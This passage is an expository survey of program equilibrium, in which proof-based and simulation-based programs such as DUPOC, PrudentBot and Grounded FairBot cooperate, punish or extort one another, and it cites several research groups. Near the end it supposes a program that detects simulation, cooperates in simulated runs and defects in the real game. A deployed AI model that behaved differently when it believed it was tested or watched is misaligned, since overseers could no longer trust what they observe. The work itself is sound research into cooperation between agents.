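Critch and colleagues warn that two institutions may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. Opening their records to each other could then set off defection that each side correctly predicts. They suggest that such institutions adopt policies like DUPOC's before becoming more transparent.

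CIMCIC and DIMCID, whose names abbreviate their rules, search for proofs of "if" statements. In formal logic, "if *P*, then *Q*" is true whenever *P* is false or *Q* is true. When two copies of CIMCIC play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that if it cooperates, the other will too. A proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines to prove this statement, so the bounded theorem applies again and both cooperate. CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC, and no opponent can exploit CIMCIC.

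DIMCID's rule sounds like a sensible precaution, which is to defect if cooperating would mean being exploited. Critch and colleagues proved that it defects against itself and against CUPOD, but they expected it to cooperate with "always cooperate". Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong. Against any given program, DIMCID defects once its limit is large enough:

1. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects.
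2. "DIMCID cooperates" is then false, so "if DIMCID cooperates, the other defects" is automatically true, and a few more lines prove it.
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. So if its defection is provable, it defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it defects.

These steps don't depend on the other program's behaviour, so DIMCID is in effect the same as "always defect". A conditional threat works by giving its target a way to avoid the harm, which DIMCID does not do.

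The same shortcut doesn't cause a problem for CIMCIC. A proof that CIMCIC defects would also make its "if" statement automatically true, but CIMCIC would then cooperate. The proof's conclusion would be false, which can't happen if the axioms are sound.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

When DUPOC meets CUPOD, no prediction of either action is self-fulfilling, so Löb's theorem doesn't settle the outcome. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but left this as an open problem. The two programs look identical except that C and D are exchanged, which suggests that they play opposite actions. The conjecture was hard to prove because the proof system might treat C and D differently. For example, a statement about cooperation might have a proof that just fits within the length limit, while the matching statement about defection needs a slightly longer one.

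Duclaux and colleagues resolved this in November 2026 by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of exactly the same length. The outcome follows in four steps:

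1. Exchanging C and D everywhere in DUPOC's text produces CUPOD, and the reverse exchange produces DUPOC.
2. Exchanging C and D in both players' programs exchanges the actions they play, because each search in the new programs succeeds exactly when the matching search in the old ones did.
3. DUPOC and CUPOD therefore play opposite actions against each other.
4. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

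Both searches fail for every *k*, so each program falls back on its default action. In the running game, this gives DUPOC's owner 5 and CUPOD's owner 0. The proof relies on the symmetry of this particular system, so the result may not hold in a system that handles the two actions differently.

Duclaux and colleagues also formalised their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the proof system can check its own proofs with limited resources, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires.

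The formalisation covers the proof system, the programs, the bounded theorem, the match between DUPOC and CUPOD, and a variant in which programs have only partial information about each other. A collection of 12 programs gives 78 pairings, including each program against its own copy. The formalisation settles 69 of them. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be.

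In one of these nine, DUPOC plays against a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. That program searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, fails to find one when it faces DUPOC, and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC must find a proof of at most *k* characters that the other program's search through all proofs of up to *k* characters fails. Listing every possible proof and checking each one would establish this, but would take far more than *k* characters.

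Not every failed search can have a short proof that it fails. One counterexample is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, within *k* characters, that it defects against its own copy, and otherwise defects. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So its search fails and it defects. If every failed search had a proof of failure that led to a proof of the resulting action within the same limit, this program would have found a proof that it defects. Nobody knows whether the proof DUPOC needs is short enough. If it is, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates.

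### PrudentBot and unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with "always cooperate" and gets 3, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting others. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, but this is very unlikely. Formally, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it, the host would have a reason to bargain with it.

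There is also a strategic reason to defect against unconditional cooperators. When both players submit FairBot, Column loses nothing by switching to "always cooperate", but Row can then gain by switching to "always defect". A program that exploited unconditional cooperators would give Column a reason to keep its threat. Critch and colleagues add that such programs might drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would leave unconditional defectors with fewer programs to exploit.

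Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot does this with two searches. It cooperates only if it finds

- a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- a proof that the other program defects against "always defect", using Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

PrudentBot defects against "always cooperate", which fails the second test because it cooperates with "always defect". FairBot and another PrudentBot each pass both tests, and an argument like the one for two FairBots shows that PrudentBot and its opponent cooperate in each case. No opponent can exploit PrudentBot, because it still cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it.

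The extra axiom is necessary because Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, as Gödel showed. FairBot defects against "always defect" because there is no proof that "always defect" cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can easily prove that "always defect" defects, but to conclude that there is no proof of the opposite, it would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent. Without the extra axiom, two PrudentBots would no longer cooperate.

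The test against a third program is necessary too. Barasz and colleagues study a class of programs that choose their actions based only on what they can prove about an opponent's behaviour. They show that if such a program looks only at how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with "always cooperate". Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it cannot tell them apart.

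Limits on proof length make PrudentBot less reliable. Duclaux and colleagues build a version with limited proof searches, but whether it cooperates with its own copy depends on the same kind of unsolved question as the nine open pairings. Two copies cooperate if there is a short enough proof that a search fails, and otherwise they both defect.

PrudentBot isn't the best reply to every program either. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with "always defect". Against TrollBot, PrudentBot gets 1, while "always cooperate" gets 3. Since an opponent can punish or reward any feature of a program, no program does best against every opponent.

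### Holding a lopsided split in place

Proofs can also enforce outcomes between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds one. When two copies play each other, both cooperate with probability *q* for large *k*. With *q* = ½ and independent random draws, each owner's average payoff in the running game is 2.25.

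Two different programs can enforce the split that gives Row 4.2 and Column 1.2. Row, as player 1, submits a demanding program:

*If there is a proof of at most k characters that the other program cooperates, cooperate with probability 0.4. Otherwise, defect.*

Column submits an accommodating program:

*If there is a proof of at most k characters that the other program cooperates with probability at least 0.4, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

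Let *A* be the statement that Row's program cooperates with probability at least 0.4, and *B* the statement that Column's program cooperates with certainty. A short enough proof of *B* makes *A* true, and a short enough proof of *A* makes *B* true. A proof of "*A* and *B*" therefore makes both true, as it did for two FairBots. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, *A* and *B* are both true for large *k*. Row's program never cooperates with probability above 0.4, so it cooperates with probability exactly 0.4, and the owners get 4.2 and 1.2.

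Neither owner can gain by submitting a different program:

- **Column deviates.** If Row's program finds a proof that Column's new program cooperates, the new program does cooperate, and Column gets 1.2 again. If it finds no proof, it defects, and Column gets at most 1.
- **Row deviates.** If Column's program finds the proof it needs, Row's new program cooperates with some probability *p* of at least 0.4. Row gets 5 − 2*p*, which is at most 4.2. If Column's program finds no proof, it defects, and Row gets at most 1.

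An ordinary FairBot defects here because it requires a proof that Row's program cooperates with certainty, which Row's program never does. Row's program then finds no proof of cooperation and defects as well, so both owners get 1. Compared with the deal, submitting FairBot lowers Column's payoff by 0.2 and Row's by 3.2.

The accommodating program, on the other hand, also reaches full cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates with certainty or not at all, and a proof that it cooperates with certainty is more than enough for the accommodating program. The four possible matches give these payoffs for large *k*:

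| | Column: FairBot | Column: accommodating program |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Row: demanding program** | 1, 1 | 4.2, 1.2 |

Two FairBots form an equilibrium, and so do the demanding and accommodating programs. If Row expects Column to accommodate, it does best to demand more, and if it expects FairBot, it does best to submit FairBot too. Programs that search for proofs can have different texts, but their terms must be compatible, and proof search doesn't determine those terms. Barasz and colleagues similarly say that applying programs like theirs to games with more than two actions or with random strategies turns those games into problems of coordination or bargaining without showing how to solve them.

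The same construction works in any two-player game. Each program plays its part of the target if it finds a proof that the other plays its own part, and otherwise punishes. By the bounded theorem, both play the target for large *k*. A deviator who provably still plays their part gets the target payoff, and any other deviator gets at most the punishment level. Programs that search for proofs can therefore enforce every payoff pair that exact-match programs enforce in Tennenholtz's theorem, provided that they can write the target probabilities exactly.

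This includes the outcomes that depend on an attack. In the running game with attacks added, Row could submit a program that defects if it finds a proof that Column's program cooperates, and otherwise attacks. A failed search would leave both owners worse off than mutual defection would, even if Column's program was going to cooperate and the search failed only because its text was hard to analyse.

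### Long searches and unreadable opponents

The simplest proof search goes through every possible text in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are a trillion six-character texts. Under Fortnow's discount for computing time, cooperation is worthwhile only if the computation takes no more than about 1.1 trillion steps, so an owner would do better to defect at once than to search for even a seven-character proof this way.

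A search doesn't have to be alphabetical, though. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, whatever the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues also conjecture that two copies of DUPOC using existing proof software could cooperate on an ordinary computer. However, a ready-made proof helps less the more the two implementations differ, and each program has to work out more for itself. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove in Lean what the programs do, because running the searches would be impractical.

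An opponent's text may also be too tangled to analyse. Suppose the opponent will cooperate, but DUPOC can't prove this within its limit. DUPOC then defects, and its owner gets 5 while the opponent's owner gets 0. DUPOC therefore cooperates only with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it rewards people for writing programs that others can understand.

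Neural networks are a difficult case. A large one consists of up to trillions of numbers adjusted by training, and Levine notes that even its designers often can't understand how it reaches its results. Revealing all the numbers counts as full disclosure in a program game, but it may not let another program prove anything useful. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their small programs and neural networks. They expect that research on how networks work internally could help by identifying parts of a network's computation that other agents can use to predict its behaviour.

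A program could also act on a probability instead of a proof. Levine discusses logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The method treats each statement as a stock and sets its price so that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits. A program could use these prices to estimate whether an unfamiliar opponent will cooperate. But if it cooperated whenever the estimate reached, say, 95%, it would lose DUPOC's guarantee, because an opponent could defect when the estimate was wrong.

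## Writing the threat as a simulation

A simulation-based program runs its opponent and responds to what the opponent does, whereas a proof-based program can respond only to what it can prove about its opponent. The simplest simulation-based program passes its own source code to the opponent as input, runs the opponent, and copies the action it returns. It cooperates with "always cooperate" and defects against "always defect". But if both owners submit this program, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on, so neither ever returns an action.

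### A small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a random exit. The program is called ε-grounded FairBot, or Grounded FairBot for short, and ε (epsilon) is a small probability that its author chooses:

```
Grounded FairBot, given the other program's text:
    with probability ε:
        play C
    otherwise:
        run the other program against Grounded FairBot
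        play whatever it plays
```

When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The probability of at least *k* nested runs is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.1, there are nine nested runs on average, and the chance of 50 or more is about 0.5%. The innermost run returns C, each run above it copies that action, and both programs cooperate. The chain still ends if only one of the two programs has the random exit.

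Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, and the real decision to the last. The program threatens to retaliate for a simulated defection rather than for one in the previous round.

### How small the chance must be

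Suppose Row submits Grounded FairBot and Column submits a different program. Column's program receives the same input whether the run is real or simulated, so if it defects with probability *d* in the real run, it also defects with probability *d* when Row's program simulates it. Row's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*. The two runs use separate random draws, so Row's defections are independent of Column's.

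If Column always defects, Row's program cooperates only when it takes the random exit, which happens with probability ε. Column then averages 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when ε is below 1/2.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. Column now cooperates with probability 1 − *d* and Row with probability 1 − (1 − ε)*d*. Putting these into the payoff formula for the running game gives

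Column's payoff = 3 + *d*[3ε − 1 − (1 − ε)*d*].

When *d* is tiny, the last term in the brackets is negligible, and Column gains if ε > 1/3. If ε ≤ 1/3, the expression in brackets is never positive, so no value of *d* is profitable. The formula covers every halting program Column could submit, so the threat deters all of them exactly when ε ≤ 1/3.

| ε | Column defects 1/6 of the time | Column always defects |
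|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 1.4 |
| 1/3 | 2.98 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 3.02 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 3.12 | 3.4 |

A rare defection earns Column 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. With probability 1 − ε it also leads Row to defect, which lowers Column's payoff by 3 because Column is almost certainly cooperating at the time. Deterrence requires 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which again gives ε ≤ 1/3. If Column always defects, Row usually defects too, and Column then gains only 1 by defecting instead of cooperating.

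Oesterheld's later note on compatibility gives a looser limit of 2/3, because the payoff for defecting on a cooperator there is 4 instead of 5. Defecting then adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other player does, so a single condition is enough to deter both occasional and constant defection.

The random exit slightly lowers the payoff Row can guarantee. Row averages 1 − ε against "always defect", and no other opponent that halts can hold Row to a lower average. An exact-match program or DUPOC would guarantee 1.

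### Which opponents it works with

Grounded FairBot responds to behaviour, so an extra space in Column's text makes no difference. Oesterheld uses Löb's theorem to show that it also cooperates with DUPOC. If a proof exists that Grounded FairBot cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, and Grounded FairBot then cooperates too, either outright or by copying DUPOC. Since a proof of its cooperation would lead it to cooperate, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

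PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against "always defect". Grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with "always defect" with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to "defects with probability at least θ". PrudentBot and Grounded FairBot then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

Like FairBot, Grounded FairBot cooperates with "always cooperate" and passes up the payoff of 5 it could get by defecting. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said it was not obvious how much of a loss this is. Column's owner might have picked at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that would defect against the first therefore risks being matched with the second, which would defect against it.

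Simulation can enforce extortion just as robustly. In the version of the running game with attacks, Row could submit this program:

*With probability ε, defect. Otherwise, run the other program. If it cooperates, defect. If it does anything else, attack.*

Column gets 0 by always cooperating. A rare defection raises its payoff to 1, but with probability 1 − ε it also triggers an attack that lowers that payoff by 3, so the threat works for any ε up to 2/3. The exact-match version of this threat required Column to submit a particular text, whereas this version accepts any program that always cooperates. That makes the demand easier to meet and the payoffs of 5 and 0 easier to reach.

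A subtler split would be hard to enforce. Suppose Row is to cooperate 40% of the time and Column always. Column's program sees one simulated action by Row, and a D could be one of the agreed defections or an extra one. The program has to cooperate either way to keep Column's side of the deal, so Row can safely defect every time.

### Why a third player breaks the method

With three players, the natural extension is for each program to run both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each run then starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new runs. If ε is 0.1, the average number of runs is 1.8 at the first level, 3.24 at the second and 5.83 at the third.

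The chain may now never end. Let *f* be the probability that a program halts. It halts if it takes the random exit, or if both of the programs it runs halt, so

*f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*².

The solutions for the halting probability are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and Cooper and colleagues show that the smaller one applies when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the program halts one time in nine.

Each program could run just one opponent, chosen at random, and copy its action. Cooper and colleagues show that this sustains cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1 and each defector keeps 2, if ε is at most 1/3. It doesn't matter who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone.

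It does matter in the earlier three-player game, where players 2 and 3 either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can only move 3 from one of them to the other.

Suppose player 2 always defects and player 3's program nearly always defects in response. Player 1 runs one of their programs, choosing each about half the time, and punishes that player if the program defects. Whichever program it runs, player 1 nearly always sees a defection, so it takes from player 2 about as often as it gives to player 2. Player 2 averages about 8 by defecting, compared with 6 for cooperating.

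Running only player 2's program is no better. If player 3 defected, player 2 would defect to punish it. Player 1 would then see player 2's defection and transfer 3 units of player 2's payoff to player 3, who would get 11.

### Choosing the time step first

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by changing the order of events. Their program first decides how many rounds of simulated play to look back on, and only then runs anything. It takes as input a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, along with the other programs, and works as follows:

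1. Count the random numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*, the time step.
2. If *T* is 0, play the opening move.
3. Otherwise, build up *T* rounds of play. In each round, run every program, including this one, on a shortened copy of the sequence with numbers missing from the front.
4. Respond to the whole history of those rounds.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so *T* is 3.

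| Round | Random numbers supplied | Earlier rounds the programs look back on |
|---|---|---|
| First simulated round | 0.04, … | 0 |
| Second simulated round | 0.81, 0.04, … | 1 |
| Third simulated round | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 2 |
| Real decision | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 3 |

Each simulated program is on an earlier time step than the program simulating it, so simulations can be nested at most *T* deep and always end. A simulated program can't detect that numbers are missing from the front of its sequence, so it can't distinguish a simulated round from the real one.

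The full history also shows who defected first. In the three-player game, player 1's program can take from the first defector, while players 2 and 3 defect once anyone else has.

### With shared random numbers

If all the programs receive the same sequence, they agree on the time step and see the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for this case. For small enough ε, their programs can enforce any payoffs that a joint lottery can produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than the punishment level. Tennenholtz's theorem also allows payoffs exactly at that level, but doesn't cover joint lotteries.

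The proof treats the program game as a repeated game. The probability that the real decision comes after exactly *k* simulated rounds is ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. These probabilities are proportional to the weights of the rounds in a repeated game where each round counts 1 − ε times as much as the one before. An equilibrium strategy in the repeated game can therefore be turned into an equilibrium program in the program game.

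In the running game, a program playing the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until it sees a defection in the history and defects from then on. The current round is real with probability ε, however many rounds the program has looked back on. A deviator gets 5 if the round is real. Otherwise it faces defection in every later round, including the real one, and gets 1. Its average payoff is 1 + 4ε, which is at most 3 if ε ≤ 1/2. Grounded FairBot needed ε ≤ 1/3 because it punishes each simulated defection only once.

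Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, obtain the same equivalence using a device that simulates the whole interaction and shows the result to all the players. The device has to be recursive, meaning that the simulated players also watch a simulation, and so on. Each time it is due to start another simulation, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that it refuses and the recursion ends. A player who has watched some simulated rounds therefore can't rule out being in one that others are watching. If the device ran only one simulation, a player watching it would know they were in the real game, where nothing they do can affect the other's choice, so both would defect.

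The players in this model care only about real payoffs. A simulated player cooperates because its action affects what the real players will do, not because anything inside the simulation can hurt it.

Kovarik and colleagues point out that grim trigger can also enforce unfair deals, such as one where a player must accept exploitation whenever the number of simulated rounds is a multiple of ten. In the running game, with a small chance of refusal, this would give the exploiter about 3.2 and the victim about 2.7. If the victim had to accept exploitation in six rounds out of every ten, the payoffs would be about 4.2 and 1.2, a split that Grounded FairBot couldn't enforce with its single simulation.

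Cooper and colleagues don't use a central device, but their programs need to guard against private randomness. A deviator could toss its own coin in each run, so its simulated actions could differ from its real one. If a simulated program uses private random numbers, the programs therefore replace its action with a warning symbol, which the policy can treat as a defection. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program doesn't need this safeguard, because they assume that programs can read each other's probabilities directly.

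The owners could create the shared numbers themselves through a jointly controlled lottery, and the programs could use the combined string of digits to generate a longer sequence. But a finite string allows only a limited number of rounds, and a program that could tell it had reached the last possible round could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when the strings are long.

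### Without shared random numbers

If each program has its own random sequence, each draws its own time step. The programs still halt, but punishments no longer coincide with the defections that provoked them, so some threats become too weak to deter defection.

Suppose the deal in the running game is that Column always cooperates and Row cooperates with probability *p*. Row's program can follow a fixed schedule, cooperating in some rounds and defecting in others, so Column's program can tell agreed defections from extra ones.

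The difficulty is that Column itself has a reason to defect. It gets 3*p* by cooperating and 1 + 4*p* by defecting, so each rare defection gains it 1 + *p*. Row's harshest response is to stop cooperating altogether, which lowers Column's payoff by 3*p*. The punishment comes at an unrelated moment, when Column is almost certainly cooperating, so deterrence requires 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2.

Row can therefore get close to 4 while Column gets 1.5, but the programs cannot reach the split of 4.2 and 1.2, because at that split each rare defection gains Column 1.4 and loses it only 1.2. With shared random numbers, Column would face defection exactly when it defected itself, and would get 1.

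This difficulty disappears when payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The average payoff then depends only on how often each player takes each action, not on whether the actions coincide. For such games, Cooper and colleagues recover a full folk theorem without shared randomness. It covers the payoffs that independent strategies can produce and that are strictly above the punishment level.

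Their three-player game is of this kind. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. Each of the other two players sees the defection with probability at least 1 − ε, and each punishment lowers player 2's payoff by 3. The expected loss is therefore at least 6(1 − ε), which exceeds the gain of 5 if ε is below 1/6.

The running game is not of this kind, because defecting adds 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. It would be if the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 4, as Oesterheld has it. Column would then gain 1 from each defection and lose 3*p* from each punishment, so *p* would only have to exceed 1/3, the same limit that Column's punishment level sets.

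### Three pirates and two lawyers

The problem is bigger when punishers need each other. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with the gold, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any pirates defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets 0. A lone defector also gets 14.
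- If two or three pirates hire lawyers, each pirate gets 9, whatever the third one does.
- A single lawyer can't stop a defector. If nobody defects, the pirate who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

With shared random numbers, pirates 2 and 3 can both hire lawyers after any simulated deviation, and two lawyers can limit the deviator's payoff to 9. A deviator gains 4 if the current round is real, which has probability ε, and otherwise loses at least 1. Cooperation is therefore stable if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, or ε ≤ 1/5.

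Now suppose each program has its own random numbers. Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. It bases this choice on a number far enough along its random sequence that every simulated round still includes it. The program therefore makes the same choice in every round of any one history, so a longer history doesn't make the others more likely to detect a defection. Pirates 2 and 3 each see a defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does.

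If they respond with lawyers, both hire one with probability at most 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. The rest of the time, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting and 10 by cooperating, which averages 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13. Overall, she gets

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

If the other pirates respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever she defects, because she comes first in the order. She also gets 10 when all three happen to cooperate. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.75 × 14 + (1/4)³ × 10, or about 10.66. Pirate 1 gains under either response or any mix of the two, so universal cooperation is not an equilibrium.

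If the two punishers could hire their lawyers at the same moments, pirate 1 would get 9 three quarters of the time and 13 otherwise, an average of exactly 10. She could still profit by defecting less often. To deter her completely, the punishers must also hire their lawyers when she defects, which shared random numbers make possible.

### Running the opponent twice

A simpler program can enforce some outcomes that Cooper and colleagues' general program can't enforce without shared randomness. In one of their trust games, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 can either be greedy and keep it all or be fair and return $4.

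| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's once and sends the money if the result is fair. If player 2's program is greedy with probability *q*, player 1 sends with probability 1 − *q*, and player 2's average payoff is (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*). This is 2 when *q* is 0 and 2.25 when *q* is 1/4, so a fair player 2 would gain by being greedy a quarter of the time.

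If player 1's program instead runs player 2's twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs are fair, player 2 averages

(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³.

This is never more than 2. Cheating a quarter of the time now earns about 1.69. Player 2 can do no better than submit a program that is always fair, and player 1 can do no better than trust it.

The two runs cause no trouble here because player 2's program doesn't run anything. More generally, Cooper and colleagues suggest that programs could sample an opponent several times, as long as every sample comes from an earlier time step.

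A single run shows one action rather than the probabilities behind it, which can also matter when no one makes threats. *Game Theory with Simulation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that when the simulated player can randomise unpredictably, simulation no longer benefits both players in every game in a general class of trust games. Simulation can still help if the simulating player can choose how much to trust the other.

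### What no simulation-based program can enforce

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no set of simulation-based programs can enforce universal cooperation in the pirates' game, however many samples the programs take. They count a program as simulation-based if it uses the other programs only by running them, and only on inputs that are either submitted programs or simulation-based programs. They also exclude programs that punish by refusing to halt.

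The number of layers of nested runs that any such program makes acts something like a time step, even if its author never planned one. A deviator can count the layers its original program would have made and defect only when the count reaches some threshold *t*. Another program detects the defection only if its own count is at least *t* + 1, because otherwise its simulations don't go deep enough.

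For the pirates, this leads to a contradiction:

1. Let *t* be the highest threshold that pirate 1's count reaches with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 defects whenever her count reaches it.
2. The others can't deter her by defecting, since she would still average at least 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. They have to use lawyers.
3. Even if pirate 3 always hired a lawyer, pirate 2 would have to hire one at least 3/4 of the time. Pirate 2's count must therefore reach *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
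4. Pirate 2 can now defect whenever his count reaches *t* + 1. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's count must reach *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But *t* was the highest threshold for which this was true.

Exact-match programs can enforce cooperation among the pirates, because a changed text always reveals the deviator. Simulation without shared randomness therefore cannot enforce every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes it can enforce is an open question. For two players, the impossibility argument does not rule out a broad class of efficient outcomes, but nobody has shown that this kind of simulation can enforce all of them.

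### Running time

Two copies of Grounded FairBot make (1 − ε)/ε nested runs on average, which is 2 if ε is 1/3 and 99 if ε is 0.01. Filan suggested to Oesterheld that this was wasteful, since two DUPOCs need only find one proof, while a smaller ε means more nested runs. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, could detect that the chain of runs will end in cooperation and that every program above will copy it. The compiled program could then return C without making the calls.

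The programs for three or more players take much longer if they work naively. At time step *T*, each program runs every program at every earlier step, and those programs do the same. With three players and *T* = 9, one program triggers 4⁹ − 1 = 262,143 simulated runs. For ε below 1/2, the number of runs grows faster with *T* than the probability of drawing *T* shrinks, so the average running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1.

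Nearly all of these runs are duplicates. There are only three distinct runs per time step, one for each program, so a time step of 9 requires 27. Memoization removes the repetition by storing each result and looking it up the next time. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is then finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the programs can decide how to respond to a history reasonably quickly.

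### Opponents that nobody can analyse

DUPOC defects against an opponent that is too complex to prove anything about, as a large neural network may be, even if that opponent would cooperate. Grounded FairBot only has to run the opponent, not prove anything about it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs in such a game could even be prompts that people write for language models to interpret.

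Simulation may also require less disclosure. With a joint simulation device, the players see each other's behaviour but not each other's source code. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to reassuring someone that you don't plan to betray them, which shouldn't require giving them your bank password.

The threat works only if the opponent cannot tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a capable agent might always be able to find out, for instance by running a randomly chosen experiment that the simulation gets wrong. A small program that receives only the other program's text has little evidence to check, but a system that can read a clock or look up the news has far more.

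If Column's program could tell a simulation from the real game, it could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. Grounded FairBot would then always cooperate, giving Row 0 and Column 5. This trick would not work against DUPOC, which cooperates only after proving what Column's program will do in the real game.

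## Judging which enforceable outcome will be reached

The folk theorem shows which outcomes programs can enforce, but not which one will be reached. In the running example, mutual cooperation, the split of 4.2 and 1.2, and mutual defection are each stable once both owners have submitted programs that support it. Owners who choose separately might submit programs that belong to different equilibria.

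### When demands collide

Suppose each owner submits the exact-match program for the lopsided split in their own favour. Row submits the text given earlier, in which the player with `MY INDEX = 1` cooperates only 40% of the time. Column submits the same text with `MY INDEX = 2`. The texts differ by one digit, so neither program finds a match. Both defect, and each owner gets 1. If the programs punish by attacking instead, each owner gets −4, which is worse than in any program equilibrium because a player can always secure −3.

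Proof-based programs can also be incompatible. The demanding program cooperates 40% of the time if it proves that the other program cooperates with certainty. If both owners submit it, neither copy finds the proof it needs, so both defect.

An owner who knew which text the other would submit would copy it, since even the smaller share beats a mismatch:

| | Column's text favours Row | Column's text favours Column |
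|---|---|---|
| **Row's text favours Row** | 4.2, 1.2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row's text favours Column** | 1, 1 | 1.2, 4.2 |

Without that knowledge, the owners might choose at random. In the equilibrium where they do, each picks the text in their own favour 16 times out of 17, so the texts fail to match about 89% of the time and each owner averages only 1.19. If a mismatch triggers mutual attacks instead, each owner picks the text in their own favour only about 61% of the time. The texts still fail to match 53% of the time, and the average payoff drops to −0.82.

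### Programs that cooperate across different designs

Some collisions happen only because exact-match programs are rigid. Oesterheld showed that DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and Grounded FairBot cooperate with one another if their settings are compatible, even though different researchers designed them using different methods.

The outcome is easy to check for some pairs of programs, such as CIMCIC and Grounded FairBot. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so that implication follows directly from its code, without Löb's theorem.

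Showing that PrudentBot and CIMCIC cooperate with each other takes one more step. PrudentBot must first prove that CIMCIC defects against "always defect", which it can do with its extra axiom. Each program then cooperates if it can prove that the other does, and Löb's theorem implies that both can, as it does for two FairBots.

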